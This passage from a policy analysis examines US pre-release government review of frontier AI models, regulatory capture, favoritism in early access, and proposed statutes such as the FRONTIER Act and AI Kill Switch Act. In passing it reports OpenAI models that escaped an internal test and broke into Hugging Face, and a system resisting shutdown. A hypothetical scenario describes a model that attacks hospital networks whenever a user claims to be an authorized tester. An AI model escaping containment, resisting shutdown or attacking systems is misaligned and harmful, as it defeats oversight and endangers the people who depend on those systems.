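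The history of testing since 2024 gives Liu's argument some support, because the practice survived a change of president and party. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the testing office after Trump revoked Biden's order, and three more companies signed agreements in May 2026, before any new order asked developers to take part.

However, the new administration wanted the tests to continue. No one has yet seen what developers would do if officials lost interest, or if one company stopped and released its models sooner than its rivals. The agreements have not become much harder to change, since the new administration was able to renegotiate them. Developers will probably keep some form of outside testing because it helps them find flaws and reassures customers. They have less reason to keep waiting for officials to approve early customers, as OpenAI's complaint in June suggests.

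### What the next president could inherit

A successor of either party might want to keep the review. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the president to require government testing and approval of powerful models. A poll of Republican voters published the same week by the Future of Life Institute found that 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

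Sacks's fear that a future administration would make the review mandatory is reasonable, but a president could not do that by rewriting Order 14409 unless a statute supported the requirement. A successor could demand reports under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, but a duty to report is much weaker than a duty to get approval.

A successor could also keep the review voluntary but change what officials ask for. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warned in early May that officials might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel compares this to China, where regulators turned algorithm registration into licensing by withholding approval until they were satisfied. The comparison goes too far, because China's registration was compulsory from the start and American courts are quick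 to stop officials who punish opinions. But a developer that is used to negotiating with officials before each release might accept a new condition without going to court.

The June 12 letter to Anthropic could be more useful to a later administration than the order. The Next Web (2026) observed that events overtook the voluntary framework "almost immediately," citing the letter and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6. No court ruled on the letter, so the next commerce secretary could reuse its legal theory against a different developer. The duty to explain a change of policy would give that developer little protection, because the export-control act exempts such decisions from APA review.

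Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes the administration's approach as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The next administration could resume or abandon such interventions without changing any regulation.

The limits on the review are easier to remove than the powers behind it. A president can revoke Order 14409, which sets the 30-day maximum, promises confidentiality and disclaims licensing, but only Congress can repeal the statutes that grant the export-control and procurement powers. A president who revoked the order would end the official framework but could still send a developer a letter like the one Anthropic received.

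## Capture by the companies and capture by the White House

Officials follow few public rules when they review frontier models, so their decisions depend heavily on whom they listen to and whom they want to please. Capture means steering a public decision process toward private or partisan interests and away from the public's. Developers could capture the review by persuading officials to adopt terms that suit them or hold back their rivals. The White House could capture it by using delays and early access to punish companies it dislikes and reward its friends. Critics allege both, but evidence for one is often evidence against the other, because we would not expect officials to punish a company that has captured them.

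### From suspicion to a test

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." An industry may want the state to give it money, limit new competitors, act against substitute products, or fix prices. Established companies often prefer limits on new competitors to cash, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. Stigler's main example was trucking, which began to take freight from the railroads in the 1920s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

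Stigler's article became the standard source for the theory of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that it never uses the phrase. Stigler later wrote that researchers should infer what a regulation was meant to do from what it actually did. But almost every regulation makes somebody richer, so researchers will almost always find winners, whether or not the regulation was meant to benefit them.

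Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore propose a stricter test. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured a regulator should:

1. Say what the public interest required, in terms that someone else could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

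A motive to capture an agency does not prove that capture occurred. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney thought the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and expected it to adopt the railroads' view of things more and more. The letter shows only that Olney expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that they had.

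Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off than with no regulation. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, the industry gets the regulator to ask less of it. This is at least as plausible for AI as the kind of capture Stigler described. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded in June that the administration still had little desire to regulate the industry.

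The hardest part of the test is deciding what the public interest required. Engstrom (2013) points out that a claim of capture depends on a difficult guess about what policy would otherwise have been. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging the public interest by the purposes of the statutes Congress has passed. But no statute governs the review of frontier models, and Executive Order 14409 aims to promote both innovation and security. Because officials can defend almost any concession to developers as serving one of those goals, capture is easier to commit and harder to prove.

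### What the leading developers asked for

In July ONCD sent a draft of the August framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to 杨's *报道：特朗普政府即将敲定AI自愿监管框架*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture." That worry is reasonable, but whether the companies' edits amount to capture depends on what they asked for and what they got.

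Only one of their requests is public. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) relays a Politico report that the companies wanted to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a developer gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI might try twenty variants of a model on a small share of ChatGPT's users before choosing one. If each variant needed a thirty-day review, development would nearly stop, so the public may benefit from this exception too. But a developer could abuse it by releasing an unreviewed model to a great many people and calling it a test. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework prevents this. They also don't know whether the companies' request changed the framework,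 since the draft may never have restricted A/B tests.

The framework also lacks a process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release, according to Axios. The July break-in at Hugging Face was such an incident. The omission suits developers, which are reluctant to publicize their failures. Axios reported that the industry sent back "red lines," or marked-up changes, but it did not report that companies had removed a reporting requirement. Officials may never have written one, because the executive order did not call for one.

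The best-documented change in the industry's favor came earlier, when the White House cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30 after some companies reportedly asked for less time. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* cites reports that the cut was critical to reducing the industry's skepticism. But the change may have been sensible. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, considered it probably an improvement because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. A critic who calls the cut capture would have to show that evaluators need more than 30 days to find the dangers that matter, and there is no public evidence of that.

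### Smaller developers and open models

The administration included some smaller developers in its meetings. In May, ONCD briefed the start-up Reflection AI on the planned executive order, along with cloud providers, chipmakers, security companies and banks (Schwartz and Palazzolo, *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*). Forlini reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the White House meeting of August 4. But a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). Semafor reported in September that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations. On any of these accounts, the small companies had less influence than the three that edited the draft.

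A start-up whose next model is unexpectedly good at hacking could be at a disadvantage, because it would enter a review process that its largest competitors helped design. It might also choose not to take part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes a fear that companies will not volunteer for a review they know too little about. The larger companies' advantage is limited, however, since Axios reported that those involved were essentially relying on memory.

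The exemption for open-weight models is the best evidence against the simple account that large companies use the review to shut out rivals. Stigler expected butter producers to want margarine suppressed, and open models are similarly substitutes for closed ones. Yet the framework exempts open models and asks the makers of the best closed models to wait. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the administration, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not.

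Other large companies wanted officials to leave open models alone. Rigsby, in *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models*, names Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and IBM among the signatories of a July letter. Forkast's *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign, and that the letter came eight days before the framework was due. Nvidia has an interest in open models because people who run them need chips. If companies captured this part of the framework, the signatories are more likely to have done so than the three developers that edited it. But the letter shows only what the signatories wanted. Officials had already circulated a draft before the letter came out, and that draft may have contained the exemption.

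Stigler's theory could also explain the exemption. He observed that small companies often get more from politics than their size would suggest. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. A theory that can explain both favors to small companies and barriers against them is hard to disprove, so evidence of what companies did is essential.

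The exemption may still hurt the developers it covers. Some of them told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. A hospital choosing between two similar models, for example, might well pick the one that officials had tested, even if the tests had nothing to do with medicine. So far, there is no published evidence that any customers have switched. These developers also do not know whether they could submit an open model if they wanted to.

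### Whether controlled access helps the leaders

The Just Security essay argues that leading developers can gain from the review even when it restricts their own models. It borrows the idea of a chokepoint from political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how some states control access to networks that others depend on. Since the June order sets no date for general release, a developer and the government could keep a covered model among their trusted partners indefinitely. Leading developers would then control access to the best technology with the government's approval, and smaller competitors would struggle to catch up.

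The reactions of companies and their lawyers to the June order give the essay some support. OpenAI published a nine-page policy paper the same day, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies "proactively" and position themselves to become trusted partners.

The argument is strongest for the partners. Suppose two security companies compete to protect hospitals, and only one gets a covered model six weeks early. That company can find flaws its rival misses, and the customers it wins may stay with it after everyone has the model. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* warned against arrangements that "privilege selected firms." The choice of partners could easily become such an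 arrangement, even if nobody intends it.

The argument is weaker for developers, because they make most of their money when many people use their models. OpenAI complained about the limited preview of GPT-5.6, and in November both it and Anthropic released new leading models broadly. Companies that wanted to restrict their best models to a small group would be unlikely to have done so. The essay also claims that informal discretion suits the leading companies and that a mandatory system would entrench them further, so neither outcome could count against its argument. OpenAI's call for mandatory evaluations may reflect a wish to burden rivals, a sincere fear of dangerous models, or a preference for known rules over phone calls. Like Olney's letter, it is evidence of what a company wanted, not of what the government did.

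### Favoring and punishing particular companies

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture by industry can be adapted to capture by politicians. A critic would have to show that officials treated a model in a way that security concerns cannot explain, and that they did so to help or hurt someone.

The strongest evidence of political motive comes from outside the review. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, although the D.C. Circuit has upheld a parallel designation. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic. OpenAI thus gained from the dispute, but this does not show that officials intended to help it.

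The review has treated competing models unevenly, but without clearly favoring any company. The Commerce Department ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 but did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and officials then only asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which it did. Hostility toward Anthropic could explain the difference, but so could the administration's claim that Anthropic had already refused to fix the problem. Officials later asked Anthropic to comment on the August framework, which they would be unlikely to do if they mainly wanted to harm the company.

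SpaceX and Meta have been treated lightly and may now avoid the review. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly spoke with Trump before he called off the signing in May, though Musk and Meta dispute the timing. But a threshold based purely on hacking ability would also leave their companies out if their closed models were less capable. The models' scores on the NSA's benchmark could show whether that explains the light treatment, but they are not public.

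Companies might also use the review against one another. The June 12 letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which had little reason to damage a company it had invested billions in. A direct competitor could bring officials a similar report to hurt a rival. Officials could guard against this by trying the reported technique on the competitor's own models before restricting anyone, but they have not said whether they do.

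Favoritism is easiest in the choice of trusted partners. ONCD's withheld messages to developers about early access indicate that officials help choose which private organizations get it. They have not published their criteria, so an outsider cannot tell whether a bank got early access because its systems were vulnerable or because its chairman was a friend of the president.

The Center for American Progress imagines a more serious abuse, in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. Officials could cite security as a reason to include a party, since Russian hackers broke into the Democrats' systems in 2016 and both committees need to find their weak points. But the favored party could use the same general-purpose model to write advertisements and analyze voters. The think tank also imagines a president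 who holds back one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family has invested release its own. There is no public evidence that either has happened. Both scenarios are good reasons to publish the list of partners after a model's general release, which would make a partisan choice easy to spot.

### Expertise and the capture of formal regulators

Officials could hardly have written a workable framework without the leading developers, because nobody else trains frontier models. For example, developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so officials had to decide which version to test, and someone who had never released a model might have chosen badly. Nolan reports that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early checkpoints, versions saved during training.

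This is a good reason to consult three developers, but it doesn't justify consulting so few other people. Independent security researchers know how attackers work, and hospitals know how long they need to repair their systems. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that the public has "no visibility" into which organizations are shaping the framework. Officials who learn about models mainly from the companies that sell them may also adopt those companies' view of which risks matter. Carpenter and Moss's book calls this cultural capture. It is less likely at the NSA, which has its own experts on hacking, than at CAISI, which has a small budget and works closely with developers.

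Defenders of the informal review can also say that a formal regulator might do no better. Londoño expects that an agency with power to approve models would also suffer from capture and politicization. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains that even useful rules can favor large companies: a large drug company can afford the FDA's required trials more easily than a small one, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many small banks to close. According to 杨, Treasury Secretary Bessent was helping to develop a proposal for an industry-funded AI regulator in July 2026.

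The Civil Aeronautics Board was a formal regulator with a clear statute and public proceedings, yet Stigler noted in 1971 that it had not allowed one new major airline to start since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss consider it perhaps the closest American case to proven capture, though they find the evidence of the airlines' role incomplete. Because the board's decisions were public, economists could count the airlines it had turned away, and senators could question its practices at hearings in 1975. Congress voted to deregulate the airlines in 1978. Formal procedure did not prevent the problem, but it left records that helped others find and correct it, and the review of frontier models leaves far fewer such records.

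### Evidence that would show capture

What is public so far is consistent with weak capture by developers, but it is also consistent with officials taking sensible advice. Some records could distinguish the two:

- **The companies' edits, alongside the draft and the final framework.** These would show what the developers changed. If officials dropped a safeguard that their own evaluators considered necessary because the companies objected to it, that would come close to meeting the whole test.
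- **The officials' reasons for exempting open models.** A memo explaining that the review could not reach Chinese models anyway would suggest an honest policy choice. A memo calling American open models dangerous but exempting them to satisfy Nvidia or Meta would suggest capture.
- **The organizations that officials refused as trusted partners.** The list of those they accepted is less useful, because any list will include some of the president's supporters. Two similar hospitals or security companies that received different answers would be more informative, especially if one had donated to a campaign.
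- **The test results for models that officials delayed.** An order to hold back a model after evaluators had cleared it, while a rival with the same results went ahead, would be strong evidence of political use.

The lawsuit over the framework may not produce the most important of these documents, the draft that the three companies marked up, because ONCD's index of withheld records does not list it.

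## What a statute could put in its place

Congress could require approval before every frontier release, let officials stop only the most dangerous models, or leave releases to developers and pay for better defenses. The proposals made since May 2026 differ mainly in who decides, what standard and deadline apply, and whether the developer gets reasons for the decision and can appeal it.

### Testing without a power to refuse

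The lightest proposal needs no new law. A month before Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, suggested that developers let CAISI test models with important new abilities two or three weeks before general release. The developer would still choose the release date. If CAISI found, using published evaluations, that a model could, for example, help criminals break into state election systems, it would tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. If CISA's director then concluded that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could draw on a federal response fund to help states find and fix their weak points.

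Developers would know the tests and the length of the wait, and officials would work on vulnerable systems instead of negotiating over customers. Ball and Frazier expect developers to take part because none wants to be the company that skipped federal testing just before a wave of attacks. That is probably true of the largest ones. But the plan does nothing about a developer that declines to take part, and two or three weeks is not long for a rural hospital to repair its network. The plan also leaves officials' other powers untouched, including the export controls they used on Fable 5.

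### Approval before every release

In *Check Before Launch*, written for the center-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting. An independent evaluator would have to examine each frontier model before its release in the United States, and a developer could not release a model that failed. Decisions would be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get models first.

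Sexton says the government already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Medicines and reactors do need government approval before they can be used, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and regulators test some of them after they go on sale.

CAISI could make the decision, or the government could license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to make it. CAISI could easily use classified evidence, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, and Sexton concedes that a White House could interfere with its decisions as the White House did with Fable 5. Private auditors would be more independent of the president, but the developers would pay them, and an auditor that often refused to approve models might lose clients. In either case, Sexton wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year, several times its current budget.

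This plan would replace the secret threshold with public requirements that apply to every developer. But it sets no deadline for a decision and describes no appeal. Those gaps matter more in a mandatory system because a developer can no longer decline to take part.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, also proposes letting the government stop or discourage releases that carry a serious danger of catastrophe, without making that power too broad. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Of these, the June order covers only cyberattacks. Amodei also wrote that stricter rules might be needed later if AI systems become more dangerous. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue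 and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI also asked for mandatory evaluations in June, but the evaluator in its plan could not block a release. A developer could therefore ignore a bad result, though it would have to explain that choice to customers and perhaps later to a jury.

The Cato Institute rejects approval systems altogether. Besides the risk of capture that Londoño fears, these systems can delay useful products. Sexton, who favors vetting, cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years. Officials who approve a dangerous product are blamed for it, while few people notice the harm when a useful product arrives late.

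Congress could reduce this problem by letting a developer release its model if officials miss their deadline. But a short-staffed agency might then let a dangerous model through without finishing its tests. Cato's objection is stronger against a permanent approval system for every new model than against a power officials could use only in an emergency.

### Power to stop a model temporarily

The Center for American Progress proposes an emergency power of this kind. The president could restrict a model for a limited time, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These protections would apply whatever legal authority officials used, so they would cover export controls, which are now largely exempt from review under the APA.

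The override would require a new law, which the president could veto, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. Congress would have more control if every restriction expired after a fixed period unless a new law extended it.

Three texts in the House deal with frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks before deploying new models, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development* (2026). The draft would also write CAISI into law, let it make rules, and override state laws on how companies develop models. The American Civil Liberties Union opposes overriding those laws because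 some harms originate in training. Sexton notes that the draft would not require anyone to decide before a release whether to block the model.

Obernolte and Trahan then developed part of the draft into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require developers to publish a report on a new frontier model's risks by the day of release, but not to get anyone's approval. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed auditor. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

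The Secretary could suspend such a model even before its release. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. The process has four steps:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The order lasts at most 45 days.
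2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request one, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
3. **Final order.** This requires written findings, which the Secretary must publish with any necessary redactions. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.
4. **Court review.** The federal trial court in Washington must set a schedule within 10 days of a lawsuit. It can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful.

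An order under the bill has to describe the danger with reasonable particularity, state what would end the restriction, and explain any repair that would help. Lutnick's June 12 letter to Anthropic would not have met these requirements. But the bill would not have gotten Anthropic before a judge any sooner, because a court generally could not review a provisional order and the June restriction lasted only eighteen days. The Secretary may also have chosen the official who conducts the hearing.

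The bill has a less obvious gap in its treatment of evidence. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a formal finding, but only "if the Secretary has published methods" that bear on it. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish any, so a department that kept its methods secret could make a finding without an assessment.

The clause that matters most for informal review makes this process the only way any federal official, including the president, can limit a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action with that purpose or effect, which might include a phone call asking for a delay. But the clause applies only if officials act substantially because of such a risk. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and nobody is known to have told OpenAI that GPT-5.6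 was about to cause a catastrophe. The clause would therefore restrict officials less when they allege a smaller danger.

The third text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX). It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown or a milder step. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill itself is narrower because the Secretary must determine that an incident has already occurred, such as a system resisting shutdown or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

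The kill switch bill would therefore do little about a first release. It excludes incidents during structured testing, which could lead to arguments over cases like the OpenAI models that escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit. The Secretary would have five days to answer the request, after which silence would count as a refusal. The order would have no time limit, and the bill requires a report to Congress but doesn't require the Secretary to give the company written reasons.

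None of these texts had become law by early December 2026. Both bills date from July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

| Design | Who decides | Standard | Time limit | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Formally, the developer | Classified threshold | 30 days of access | Shared "as appropriate" | None |
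| Ball and Frazier | The developer | Published evaluations | Two or three weeks | Test findings | None |
| Sexton | CAISI or licensed auditors | Safe to release | Not specified | As public as practicable | Not specified |
| Center for American Progress | The president | Not specified | Temporary | Mandatory disclosure | Courts, perhaps Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Written findings | Hearing, then court |
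| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | An incident has occurred | None | Report to Congress | Reconsideration, then court |

None of the designs specifies how officials should choose the organizations that get a model early. Sexton would keep early access for trusted defenders, and an order under the FRONTIER Act could restrict a model to particular people. Favoritism would remain possible under either design unless Congress also required officials to publish their criteria.

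### The legal limits on licensing

A licensing law would give officials the authority they now lack, but it would have to satisfy rules that an informal request avoids. If courts treat models or their answers as speech, a licensing requirement is a prior restraint. Mark and Scher think courts could uphold it if the law set clear standards, required prompt decisions, provided access to a court, and put the burden on the government to justify a refusal.

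These safeguards come largely from a 1965 case about a Baltimore theater owner who showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The Supreme Court held that censors must quickly either license a film or go to court themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has to sue instead, and can do so only after a final order. Courts might accept this for a rule that has nothing to do with a speaker's message. In a 2002 case about permits for large gatherings in Chicago's parks, the Court did not require the city to go to court, though it still expected adequate standards and effective judicial review.

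The government could fairly easily defend a test of whether a model can break into a network as content-neutral. But testing whether the model will explain how to make a pathogen concerns what it tells people, so a court might require the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher find some support for the government in a 2010 case, in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that they were about to attack the United States. Congress could probably defend a well-designed license on this basis. It would have much more trouble defending a law that made the current review compulsory, because a classified threshold gives developers no clear standard.

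Writing the standards would also take time. A White House office can review an important proposed rule for up to 90 days. The public then normally has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the office can review the final version for another 90 days. These steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time the agency spends drafting the rule and answering comments. If an agency had started when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, the 240 days would have ended in March 2027, after at least two more generations of OpenAI's models. The two White House reviews alone could take up the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for its main rules.

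The Paperwork Reduction Act also requires an agency to get approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. There are fewer than ten leading developers, but federal regulations treat a reporting requirement in any general rule as applying to at least ten. Mark and Scher say approval can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. The agency can complete some of these steps while it writes its rule, and the White House budget office can approve urgent requests faster.

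These delays apply when an agency writes or changes the rules, not each time it reviews a model. But hacking tests go out of date within months, so an agency might have to repeat the process often. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt AI licensing from White House review, public comment and the paperwork law. Skipping White House review would do developers little harm and might reduce political interference. Skipping public comment would be a worse tradeoff, because officials could again write the standards with only a few large companies. Congress could instead let new tests take effect at once and require officials to take comments afterward.

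The APA's licensing rules would also apply to a license required by statute. An agency normally has to give the license holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking a license, except in cases of willful violations or danger to the public. Mark and Scher suggest licenses that expire, so that developers do not gain an indefinite right to them. Expiration dates would help the government less than it seems, because a license for a continuing activity stays valid while the agency considers a timely renewal application.

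Hearings would mainly take up the time of skilled government staff. An evaluator who spends two weeks defending one test cannot examine the next model during that time, and a dispute over classified results requires lawyers with security clearances. CAISI could not handle many such cases on its current budget, but there might not be many, because there are so few frontier developers.

### A disputed release, day by day

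Suppose Congress combined Third Way's mandatory review with a 30-day limit on the government's decision and the FRONTIER Act's appeal process. A developer submits a nearly finished model, and the two sides disagree about what the tests mean:

- **Day 1:** The developer submits the model.
- **Day 30:** Officials block the release in writing because the model attacks hospital networks whenever a user claims to be an authorized tester. The developer replies that an older public model does the same.
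- **Day 32:** The developer requests a hearing.
- **Day 62:** The Secretary upholds the finding on the last permitted day and issues a final order.
- **Day 63:** The developer sues.
- **Day 73:** The court reaches its deadline for setting a schedule. It has no deadline for a ruling.

OpenAI waited thirteen days between the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and its general release. If this process had started on June 26, the day of the preview, the hearing decision could have come as late as August 26, and the court could have set its schedule as late as September 6. On that schedule, any win for OpenAI would have come after it began releasing a better model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3.

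The comparison is a little unfair to the statute, because the thirteen days came on top of OpenAI's talks with officials before the preview. A developer that submitted its model a month before a planned launch would lose no time if officials cleared it. Unlike OpenAI, it would also know the standard and the deadline for an answer.

Even a developer that disagreed with the finding would often do better to repair the safeguard. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must answer a request to lift an order within 14 days, so a developer that submitted its repair on day 35 would have an answer by day 49. Developers would therefore still feel some of the pressure to give in that they feel now. But the developer would know from the written reasons what to repair, and if officials published those reasons, its competitors could check their own models for the same weakness.

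To make the appeal useful, Congress would need to shorten it. A statute could give an independent hearing officer seven days to decide, and a court 14 days to rule on a lawsuit filed the day after the officer's decision. If the developer requested a hearing on day 31, the dispute would end by day 53. Officials could reasonably prepare their evidence in a week, since they would have just finished the tests.
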